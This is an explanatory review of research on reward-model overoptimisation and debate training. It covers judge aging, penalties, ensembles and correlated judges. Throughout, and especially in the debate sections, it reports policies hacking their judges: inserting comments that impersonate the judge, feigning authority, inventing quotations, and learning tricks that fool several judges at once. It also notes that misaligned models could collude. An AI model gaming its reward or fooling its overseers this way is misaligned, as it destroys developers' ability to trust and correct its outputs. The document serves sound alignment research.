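$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi\,\partial \theta}$$

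In the length example, the policy's score is $wn$ and retraining sets $w = 6 - n$. The first part of the gradient is $w$, or $6 - n$, and the second is $n$ times the rate at which $w$ changes, or $-n$. At 400 words ($n = 4$), these are 2 and −4. Ordinary training uses only the first part, so it makes answers longer, although the full gradient of −2 favours shorter ones. The full gradient is zero at 300 words, where quality peaks.

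### Adding the missing part

Gauthier and colleagues' remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds a correction to each answer's score to stand in for the second part. The exact correction requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the reward model, which is impractical for large models. They simplify it to

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\lVert \nabla_\phi\, r(x,y) \big\rVert^2$$

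where $r$ is the reward model's score and $U$ the true quality. The squared length of the gradient measures how much training on the answer would change its own score. The correction lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. In the example, a reward model trained on 400-word answers gives a 500-word answer 10 points when it deserves 5, so the correction counts against it.

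Gauthier and colleagues note that the exact form of the steering term gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model towards overrating them. The simplification also removes this danger.

Developers rarely know an answer's true quality, so the researchers also propose a "lookahead" version that uses only the reward model. It replaces the correction with the change in the answer's score at the last retraining. If that retraining lowered the score, the reward model was probably overrating that kind of answer.

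They first tested the simplified correction in a simulation with a known measure of quality. The policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, and a small neural network served as the reward model. Standard training moved towards the best point at first and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it.

The language model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and ran for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers of up to 32 tokens to one prompt. Training reinforced the answer with the highest score, with or without a correction, and the reward model then trained on a label comparing that answer with a reference answer. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting Llama model, chose the answer to which it gave the higher average probability per token. After training, Qwen3.5-9B compared the policies' answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions.

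| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified correction against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Simplified correction against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 |

Two things other than foresight may explain the simplified correction's clear lead. It used the judge's preferences on all eight answers, while standard training got a label only for the chosen one. The judge also preferred answers that the starting model was likely to write, so the correction may have worked partly like a KL penalty. The lookahead version did not use the judge's preferences when choosing answers, which makes it the fairer test, but its lead was small and came from a single training run. This version correctly identified whether the reward model was overrating or underrating an answer in about 93% of cases. Scores on general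 knowledge tests were nearly the same for all three policies.

### Why the two studies disagree

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reduced overoptimisation, while Gauthier and colleagues found that retraining could sustain it. Differences in their set-ups explain most of the conflict.

| | Wolf and colleagues, best version | Gauthier and colleagues, simulation | Gauthier and colleagues, Llama |
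|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |
| New labels per round | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Old labels kept | All | Latest 50 in total | None |
| Reward model | Trained afresh each round | Small network, updated | Only the final layer updated |
| Policy starts from | The original model | The previous round | The previous round |

Two changes that made Gauthier and colleagues' simulation more like Wolf's experiment reduced the collapse. Widening the network's two layers from 32 units to 256 largely eliminated it. Keeping every label let standard training approach the best point even with the small network, although raising the number of stored labels from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. Conversely, Wolf's policies failed when training continued from the previous round's policy, as it always did in Gauthier's simulation.

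In the length example, a reward model that could fit a curve, and whose training data kept labels from answers of several lengths, would also recover $6n - n^2$ exactly and lead the policy to write 300-word answers. Steering matters most when the reward model is too simple to represent quality or learns only from the latest answers, and a developer can fix both problems without a new training objective.

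### When the judge itself is wrong

Wolf's study has the same limit as the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, because the gold model also graded the results and its labels were therefore correct by definition. The study shows that fresh labels can bring a small reward model closer to the model that supplies them, but not what happens when that model is wrong. Gauthier's experiments also retrain the reward model on labels from a source assumed to be correct.

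Suppose the judge in the length example overrates long answers and scores them by $10n - n^2$, which peaks at 500 words. A flexible reward model trained on all its labels will learn this curve perfectly, and the policy will settle on 500-word answers, whose true quality is 5 when it could have reached 9. Fresh labels in each round will follow the same curve, so they won't correct the error. If the same judge also graded the results, as in Wolf's design, the experiment would look like a complete success.

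Fresh labels from the same judge do not change the gap between its judgments and people's, and a reward model that predicts those labels better may even let the policy exploit the judge's errors more precisely.

### How judges age

A judge whose weights stay fixed can become less accurate when the answers it compares change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this on DeepScaleR, a collection of olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. They used three methods to train each of three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, as judges. The training pairs came from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems, and each pair contained one right and one wrong solution from the same model.

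All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on pairs from newer models that solved 42–50% of the problems. Part of the drop may be because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. A second comparison controlled for this by testing two judges on the same new pairs. Judges trained on the newer models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than judges trained on the older models' answers, so outdated training data reduced accuracy.

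Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers recovered much of this. With DPO, it reduced the advantage of a judge trained only on new answers from 4.3 points to zero for one model, from 4.4 to 0.7 for another, and from 7.0 to only 3.3 for the third. Almost every judge also did worse on questions it had not trained on, by as much as 10 points.

The newer models in these tests had not trained against the judges. A policy that has learned a judge's weaknesses will probably produce answers that are even harder for that judge to assess. Singh and colleagues could also update their judges only because they knew the correct answers. Retraining a judge on its own verdicts would give it new answers to learn from but no information about its mistakes.

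### Correcting the judge from outside

For essays or research plans, that information has to come from people or from a better judge. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much of it a judge needs. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. In each case, the judge was based on the same model as the policy. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, stood in for a human expert who reviews only some of the answers. Because no people gave feedback, the results show how a limited number of better judgments can help, but not how well human reviewers would provide them.

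Training each policy directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 reviews and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. With the uncorrected judge, and with the expert used only to decide when to stop, the policies achieved 8% and 39% of these gains.

| How the expert corrected the judge | Stories: share of gain | Stories: reviews saved | Plans: share of gain | Plans: reviews saved |
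|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rubric in the judge's prompt | Up to 35% | 50-fold | About 35% | 30-fold |
| Fine-tuning on fewer reviews | About 80% | Up to 20-fold | 100% | 10-fold |
| Fine-tuning on more reviews | 100% | 3-fold | 100% | Less than 10-fold |

Rewriting the prompt helped the weak story judge once, but later rewrites added little, and for research plans rewriting worked no better than leaving the judge unchanged. After a policy had trained against the judge, a revised prompt generally could not restore the judge's original agreement with the expert. Fine-tuning the judge's weights worked much better. It began with several thousand reviews of the original policy's answers and added reviews of current answers every few hundred steps.

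The form of the feedback also mattered. Ye and Benton trained another story judge on only the scores from the same number of expert reviews. Each update brought the judge back into agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps each time. The policy took far longer to overoptimise against judges that learned from the expert's written reasoning. Written comments without scores worked as well as full reviews, which is useful because people may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to mark it out of 100.

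Timing matters because, like Wolf and colleagues, Ye and Benton found overoptimisation hard to reverse. When they corrected the judge through its prompt, they had the expert review about 100 answers after every 50 training steps, and updated the judge if the expert's scores had fallen significantly. Most of the expert's reviews in those runs were used for this monitoring and for choosing between prompts, and only a few went into the prompts themselves.

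The policies lost variety even when the judgments were better. When Ye and Benton trained them directly on the expert's scores for longer, their outputs collapsed onto a few similar answers, and the researchers had to choose a stopping point by hand.

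## How much do penalties and combined judges prevent?

Correcting a judge with outside information takes expert reviews, often thousands of them. Some cheaper remedies need no new labels. A developer can change the training objective to steer the policy away from answers with unreliable scores, or combine several scorers in the hope that one detects errors another misses.

### What a KL penalty limits

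A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers are excellent, and another 1% are poor but end with a false claim to have checked the facts. A policy that writes only the excellent answers, in the same proportions as before, has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. A policy that writes only the answers with the false claim has the same divergence. Since the penalty is the same for both, training favours the one the judge scores higher, and a judge that overrates the claim will push the policy towards making it.

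Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty's only effect on the gold score was to make it level off sooner, much as stopping early would. The penalty also let the policy earn a higher score from the reward model at the same divergence, with no matching gain in the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might give a different result.

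Early stopping preserves the best policy that training has reached, but only if the developer has a standard from outside the training loop to tell when quality peaks. Early stopping cannot improve on that policy. Ye and Benton's story-writing policy, for example, gained little when their expert only chose the stopping point. A KL penalty also failed to protect the 14-billion-parameter judge described earlier.

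### Penalising rare answers more heavily

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more common an answer has become. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

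$C$ is 100 for a policy that writes only answers from the reference model's rarest 1%. Narrowing this to the rarest 0.01% raises $C$ to 10,000 but only doubles the KL divergence, from 4.6 to 9.2.

The ratio matters because labels on the reference model's answers provide little information about answers that model rarely writes. If a reward model's root-mean-square error is $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's answers, its average error on the policy's answers is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. An error of 0.1 could therefore grow to as much as 1 when $C$ is 100.

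The χPO method changes one part of the DPO loss, replacing the logarithm of the ratio $u = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with $u + \log u$. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's best policy can make an answer up to 22,000 times as common as it was in the reference model. The limit under χPO is $1 + 1/\beta$, or 11 times.

In an example adapted from the paper, the reference model writes a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It also writes each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time. One is worth 1, and the other is worthless, as is everything else the model writes. If the labels include neither rare answer, the learned scores may swap their values. With the values swapped and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's best policy writes the worthless rare answer 60% of the time, while χPO's writes it 3% of the time and the decent answer 93%. Raising DPO's $\beta$ to 0.3 reduces the worthless rare answer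 to 4%, but the policy then writes the other worthless answers 15% of the time, compared with 4% for χPO at $\beta = 0.1$.

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
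| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the usual set-up, with $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, the methods performed about equally well. χPO did better when the penalty was weak or training went on too long, but even χPO got worse after four passes with $\beta = 0.05$.

Huang and colleagues prove that, given enough labels, χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. The guarantee doesn't extend to excellent answers that the reference model rarely writes. The proof also assumes that the labels depend on true quality according to the Bradley–Terry model, so when one judge supplies all the labels, "quality" means whatever that judge prefers.

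The limit on how common an answer can become offers some protection against a biased judge, because it also applies to exploits. At $\beta = 0.1$, an exploit that starts in 1 of every 1,000 answers could reach only about 1% of answers. But if each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the limit resets, and three rounds allow a 1,331-fold increase.

### Imitating the preferred answers

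Another remedy adds an imitation term to DPO. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call the result regularised preference optimisation (RPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The imitation term rewards the policy for keeping each winning answer probable, and $\eta$ sets the term's weight. DPO's own $\beta$ changes only how hard each pair pushes the policy, whereas the imitation term also changes the direction. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, DPO could not rule out a policy that nearly always wrote the unlabelled C. The imitation term penalises that policy for making A and B improbable.

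Liu and colleagues derive the term from a contest between the policy and a pessimistic reward model. The reward model must fit the labels but otherwise scores the policy's answers as low as possible, so answers the labels give little information about get low scores. This gives a guarantee if the data cover a good policy's answers, even if they cover bad answers poorly. The derivation also requires the family of reward models to meet a convexity condition. Huang and colleagues object that language models don't meet this condition, and they construct a case in which DPO with an imitation term still overoptimises.

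RPO's measured gains over DPO are small. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers in 56% of 150 comparisons for a model based on Mistral 7B, and in 54% for one based on Gemma 7B. The standard error is about 4 points, so chance could explain either result. RPO did keep the winning answers more probable than DPO did, as intended. But if the judge picks winners partly for their length, the policy imitates their length too.

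### Giving less weight to outdated pairs

DPO's implicit penalty weakens as the policy moves. Let $\rho$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. Near the starting point, the loss on a pair is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2$$

The linear term pushes the policy toward the winning answer, and the squared term limits how far the policy moves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, point out that the squared term acts like a KL penalty only if the pairs come from the current policy. If the pairs were generated earlier by the reference model, the term limits changes only on that model's answers, and probability can shift to other answers.

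One remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the winner and by the same ratio for the loser, with a cap so that a few pairs don't dominate. If both answers are a tenth as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the pair's loss is multiplied by a hundredth. Without the cap, the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on new pairs sampled from the policy, as long as the reference model can write everything the policy writes. In practice, the policy drifts away from most old pairs, their weights shrink, and training nearly stops on its own.

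Nguyen and colleagues compared these methods on summaries, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a gold reward model. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO, RPO and DPO with a length penalty all peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. χPO and the weighted method avoided this. On a dialogue dataset at the usual $\beta$ of 0.05, GPT-4 preferred the weighted method's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO, 67.2% for χPO and 66.5% for RPO. The stronger penalties therefore lowered quality somewhat where DPO was not failing badly.

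Weighting makes training on old labels more like training on fresh ones, but it cannot supply labels for answers that haven't been judged. None of these methods changes the judge's preferences.

### Length, the best-documented bias

When a developer knows what the judge overrates, the objective can penalise it directly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds. The scorer was a 34-billion-parameter reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings, and each round's policy became the next round's reference. From the second round on, they used this loss:

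$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.02. If the winner is 100 tokens longer, the length term adds 2, as though the policy already favoured the winner, so the pair produces a weak update. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the term subtracts 2, and at the start of a round the pair produces an update about seven times as strong as when the winner is 100 tokens longer. A judge's 60% preference for an answer that is 20 tokens longer corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, which a penalty of 0.02 per token, or 0.40 in total, almost exactly cancels.

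The table compares the results after three rounds. The win rates are against GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 Preview scored out of 10.

| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 17.7% | 1,376 | 6.59 |
| No length penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | about 5,600 | 6.41 |
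| Length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 2,045 | 7.02 |

Without the penalty, answers grew to nearly three times the length of GPT-4's and included meaningless repetition. The paper's text gives this version's length-controlled win rate as 12%, but its table gives 45.5%. The 12 is probably the gap in percentage points between the raw and length-controlled win rates. The penalty lowered the raw win rate but improved the other two measures.

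The penalty did not fix everything. On Arena-Hard, a single round of ordinary DPO scored 22.1%, ahead of three rounds with the penalty (20.7%) or without it (18.1%). Accuracy on school maths fell from 72.0% before training to 65.8% after three penalised rounds. GPT-4's preferences shaped both the training scores and the grades, so the experiment could not detect other biases that the scores and grades shared.

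Correcting for one bias can strengthen the others. Suppose a score adds up three independent, normally distributed features with equal variance: true quality, length and a confident tone. For a given KL divergence, the best-scoring policy moves equally far along all three. If the developer removes length from the score, the best-scoring policy at the same KL divergence moves 22% further along each of the other two. Quality improves more than before, but the confident tone also becomes more exaggerated.

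Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction might have worsened overoptimisation in their runs. In the dialogue test by Nguyen and colleagues, the length-penalised policy had a higher win rate than DPO when a reward model was the judge (83.9% against 81.8%), but a much lower one when GPT-4 was the judge (58.0% against 71.1%). A length penalty removes useful detail as well as padding.

Developers can penalise only the biases they have found and can measure, and few biases are as easy to measure as length. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, expect judges to have many biases, because a judge reduces a complex judgement to one number, which best preserves the traits that are easy to recognise.

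### Combining reward models

An ensemble of reward models might catch errors that nobody has identified, as long as its members disagree about them. Suppose three reward models score an answer 2, 2 and 8. Averaging gives 4, and taking the worst score gives 2. A third option is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance here is 8, so a multiple of 0.5 gives 0. But if all three models give a worthless answer a score of 8, all three rules return 8.

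Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on the same labels but with different random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels.

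With best-of-$n$ selection from up to 12,500 answers, the worst-score and variance rules prevented overoptimisation. Averaging did not when labels were noisy, because one model's large error can still raise the average. The ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, relative to a single reward model. With PPO, the worst-score and variance rules also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

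The set-up favoured ensembles because the gold model's labels were correct by definition and the added errors were random, so different reward models were likely to make different mistakes.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference labels and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles of separately pretrained models with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

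All 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out labels, but two that were pretrained separately disagreed on the best of 16 summaries more than half the time. The largest ensembles of separately pretrained models selected summaries that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same data made these comparisons. PaLM 2 found more reward hacking when it graded the policies trained with reinforcement learning, so the larger reward model had probably scored those policies too highly.

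Even in the most varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models generally scored the same changes higher, so disagreement between them did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models in an ensemble disagree on close calls but can all extrapolate the same way on answers far from their training data.

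Weight averaging combines several reward models into one by averaging their parameters, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. The weights only correspond if the models share a pretrained starting point, so the method can't use the more varied ensembles, whose members are pretrained separately. The merged model also gives only one score, so there are no separate scores to compare for disagreement or to take the lowest from. In the four-round study by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the weights of successive small reward models worked about as well as using only the newest one.

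If one judge labels the training data for every reward model in an ensemble, combining the models can remove only the errors they made in copying the judge. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is best for the members' average score. If the members share a bias that remains in this average, the policy will have it too.

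### When more judges help

Different judges might not share a bias, so a developer could accept an answer only if several judges approve it. If three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three will accept $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of wrong answers.

| How the three judges err | Wrong answers that all three accept |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% |
| Half of each judge's errors common to all three | 10.1% |
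| Always together | 20% |

Adding judges hardly helps in the middle case, because 10% of wrong answers would get past every judge, even if there were a hundred. Requiring unanimity also means rejecting more correct answers. If each of three judges independently rejects 10% of correct answers, together they reject 27%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent real judges are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The standard for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth about

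$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Five would have been worth nearly 2, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6.

A majority vote of the panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than 0.1%. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. Weighting the judges by reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Some of the sentences were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them too, but Kohli found a similar figure,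 2.0 effective votes, when the judges chose the better of two answers.

Kohli's judges assessed fixed items, whereas training changes the answers being judged. In the middle row of the table, a wrong answer that exploits a weakness shared by all the judges always earns the reward, and any other wrong answer earns it once in 729 attempts. Training therefore strongly favours answers that exploit the shared weakness, even if it starts as a small part of the judges' errors. This fits Zhou's finding that a policy rewarded only when judges from three model families all approved learned to fool all three more often.

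## Does a trained critic protect the judge?

Combining judges helps little when they share weaknesses, because each of them still sees only the policy's side of the case. Debate training adds an opponent. One player, the solver, writes a solution. A second player, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong, and a frozen judge reads both and decides. If the solver's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1-r$, so each gains only what the other loses:

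$$\max_{\text{solver}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}[r]$$

The judge's weights never change, but the judge now receives objections it might not have generated itself. The critic also keeps training. If the solver finds a new way to fool the judge, the critic can get a higher reward by pointing it out.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei made the proposal in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that people could judge a debate between two AI systems about a task too complicated for people to judge directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions. The researchers assigned the answers that the models argued for, so the experiment tested the judge's accuracy and not whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

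### The maths experiment

Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that second question on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The researchers used the known answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the policy for matching them.

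The same policy played both solver and critic, with different prompts. Each player reasoned in private, and the judge saw only the finished solution and the critique. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The critic lost some reward if its critique exceeded the run's limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that, after training, a developer would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate.

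To track how well the judge was doing, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = (1-m-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}$$

Here $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $p$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $m$ is the share of correct answers it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 90% of the time, and its MCC is 0.73. If the policy then learns to get 20 of the 25 wrong answers accepted, the judge is still right 75% of the time, but its MCC falls to 0.19.

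### Training without a critic

In the baseline, the judge scored the solver's answers without a critique. The reward kept rising, but accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

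A larger set of problems would probably not have prevented this. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the policy exploited the judge sooner, but it eventually did so with the full set too. The difference in reward between training and held-out problems was also smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it came from known answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem.

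### What the critic changed

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's MCC held steady for much longer. The run that rewarded known answers peaked at 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered a little under half of what the baseline lost by relying on the judge:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The plateau matters more than the two points. The baseline's 72.6% is its peak accuracy, which the researchers could identify only because they had the answers. A developer without answers would see the reward rising and keep training. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and used only half of each batch to train the solver. But a developer who trained for too long would lose much less accuracy with debate.

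The 45% figure is rough because the known-answer result comes from a single run. Based on three baseline runs and four debate runs, the analysis gives a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that this probability is overconfident, because the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs had similar results despite different word limits and, in one run, a different prompt, so the benefit did not depend on one particular setting.

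The critic learned to make two main kinds of objection. It pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which worked well on the judge, and it objected to ambiguities, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers, which occasionally won a few votes. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But the critic gets no reward when the judge accepts a solution, and by late training it rarely conceded that one was correct.

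Rewards also overrode the solver's instructions. In one test, the prompt told the solver to give a wrong final answer. The solver complied at first, sometimes clumsily ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"), but training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call this a mild test because a model that had learned to mislead during earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

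### Weaker judges and other remedies

A judge that can't solve the problems itself should depend more on the debate. To test this, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With the critic and the reply, the solver nearly matched the accuracy it reached with the normal judge and a critic. With the normal judge, the reply didn't help.

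The debates were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. The solver's first answers, which are the only part a developer would keep, still improved.

Simpler changes to the baseline failed. One was to ask the judge which of two solutions was better, in the hope that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The policy exploited this judge faster than it exploited the baseline judge. A comparison has to reward one solution even if both are wrong, so the outcome can depend on which presentation the judge favors. Another change, making the solver write short numbered steps, lowered peak accuracy and led to a steeper decline. In preliminary tests, debates that allowed draws or used a frozen model as the critic did about as well as the baseline or worse.

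### When the critic fools the judge

Debate training gives the critic its own incentive to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even with a limit, the critic used bold type, capitals and emphatic claims that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. They think the critic has a built-in advantage, because it responds to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack. They expect the critic to exploit the judge in debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a limit of 150 words may keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

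Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less favourable result. Their policy was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that could already solve most of the problems, so they held it back, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest, by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The solver's accuracy rose during training, and when the judge was weak, it rose further with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In longer debates, the critic would first agree that a solution looked correct, then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

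The solver can improve while the judge gets worse because the solver's training depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct answers than wrong ones. The table illustrates this with made-up acceptance rates.

| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Advantage of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, and the solver has found an exploit | 90% | 95% | −5 points |
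| The critic exposes real mistakes | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| The critic condemns everything, and the judge partly resists | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| The critic always wins | 2% | 2% | None |

The third row resembles the results of Wells and colleagues. The judge rejects most correct answers, but the solver still does better by being correct. The last row resembles the debates without a word limit, in which the solver had almost nothing to learn from. A developer who can't measure accuracy would struggle to tell the two cases apart, because the solver loses most of its debates in both.

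The judge is part of the difficulty. Brown-Cohen and Kenton froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic that can recognise a mistake may still fail to persuade the judge, and more training on the same judge's verdicts won't necessarily help.

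Other debate formats can fail too. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a game in which one player makes claims and another, the estimator, assesses how likely they are to be true. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, even though the game favours honest play in theory. Debate also assumes that both players try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

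### Does the critic have to be trained?

Training a critic makes reinforcement learning slower and harder to stabilise, so a fixed critic would be preferable if it worked as well. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tested this by selecting among sampled answers instead of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, proof and puzzle questions, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model judged every combination. The group could then calculate what would happen if the solver submitted its most successful solution out of $n$ and the critic its most damaging critique out of $m$.

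On the programming questions, choosing the solution the judge liked best raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the fall in accuracy. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no detectable further difference, which suggests that having a critic was enough. But there were too few questions to detect small effects. And because the method only selects among answers from an unchanged model, it leaves out the main danger of a fixed critic, which is that a policy whose weights change can learn a trick on one problem that gets past the critic on every other.

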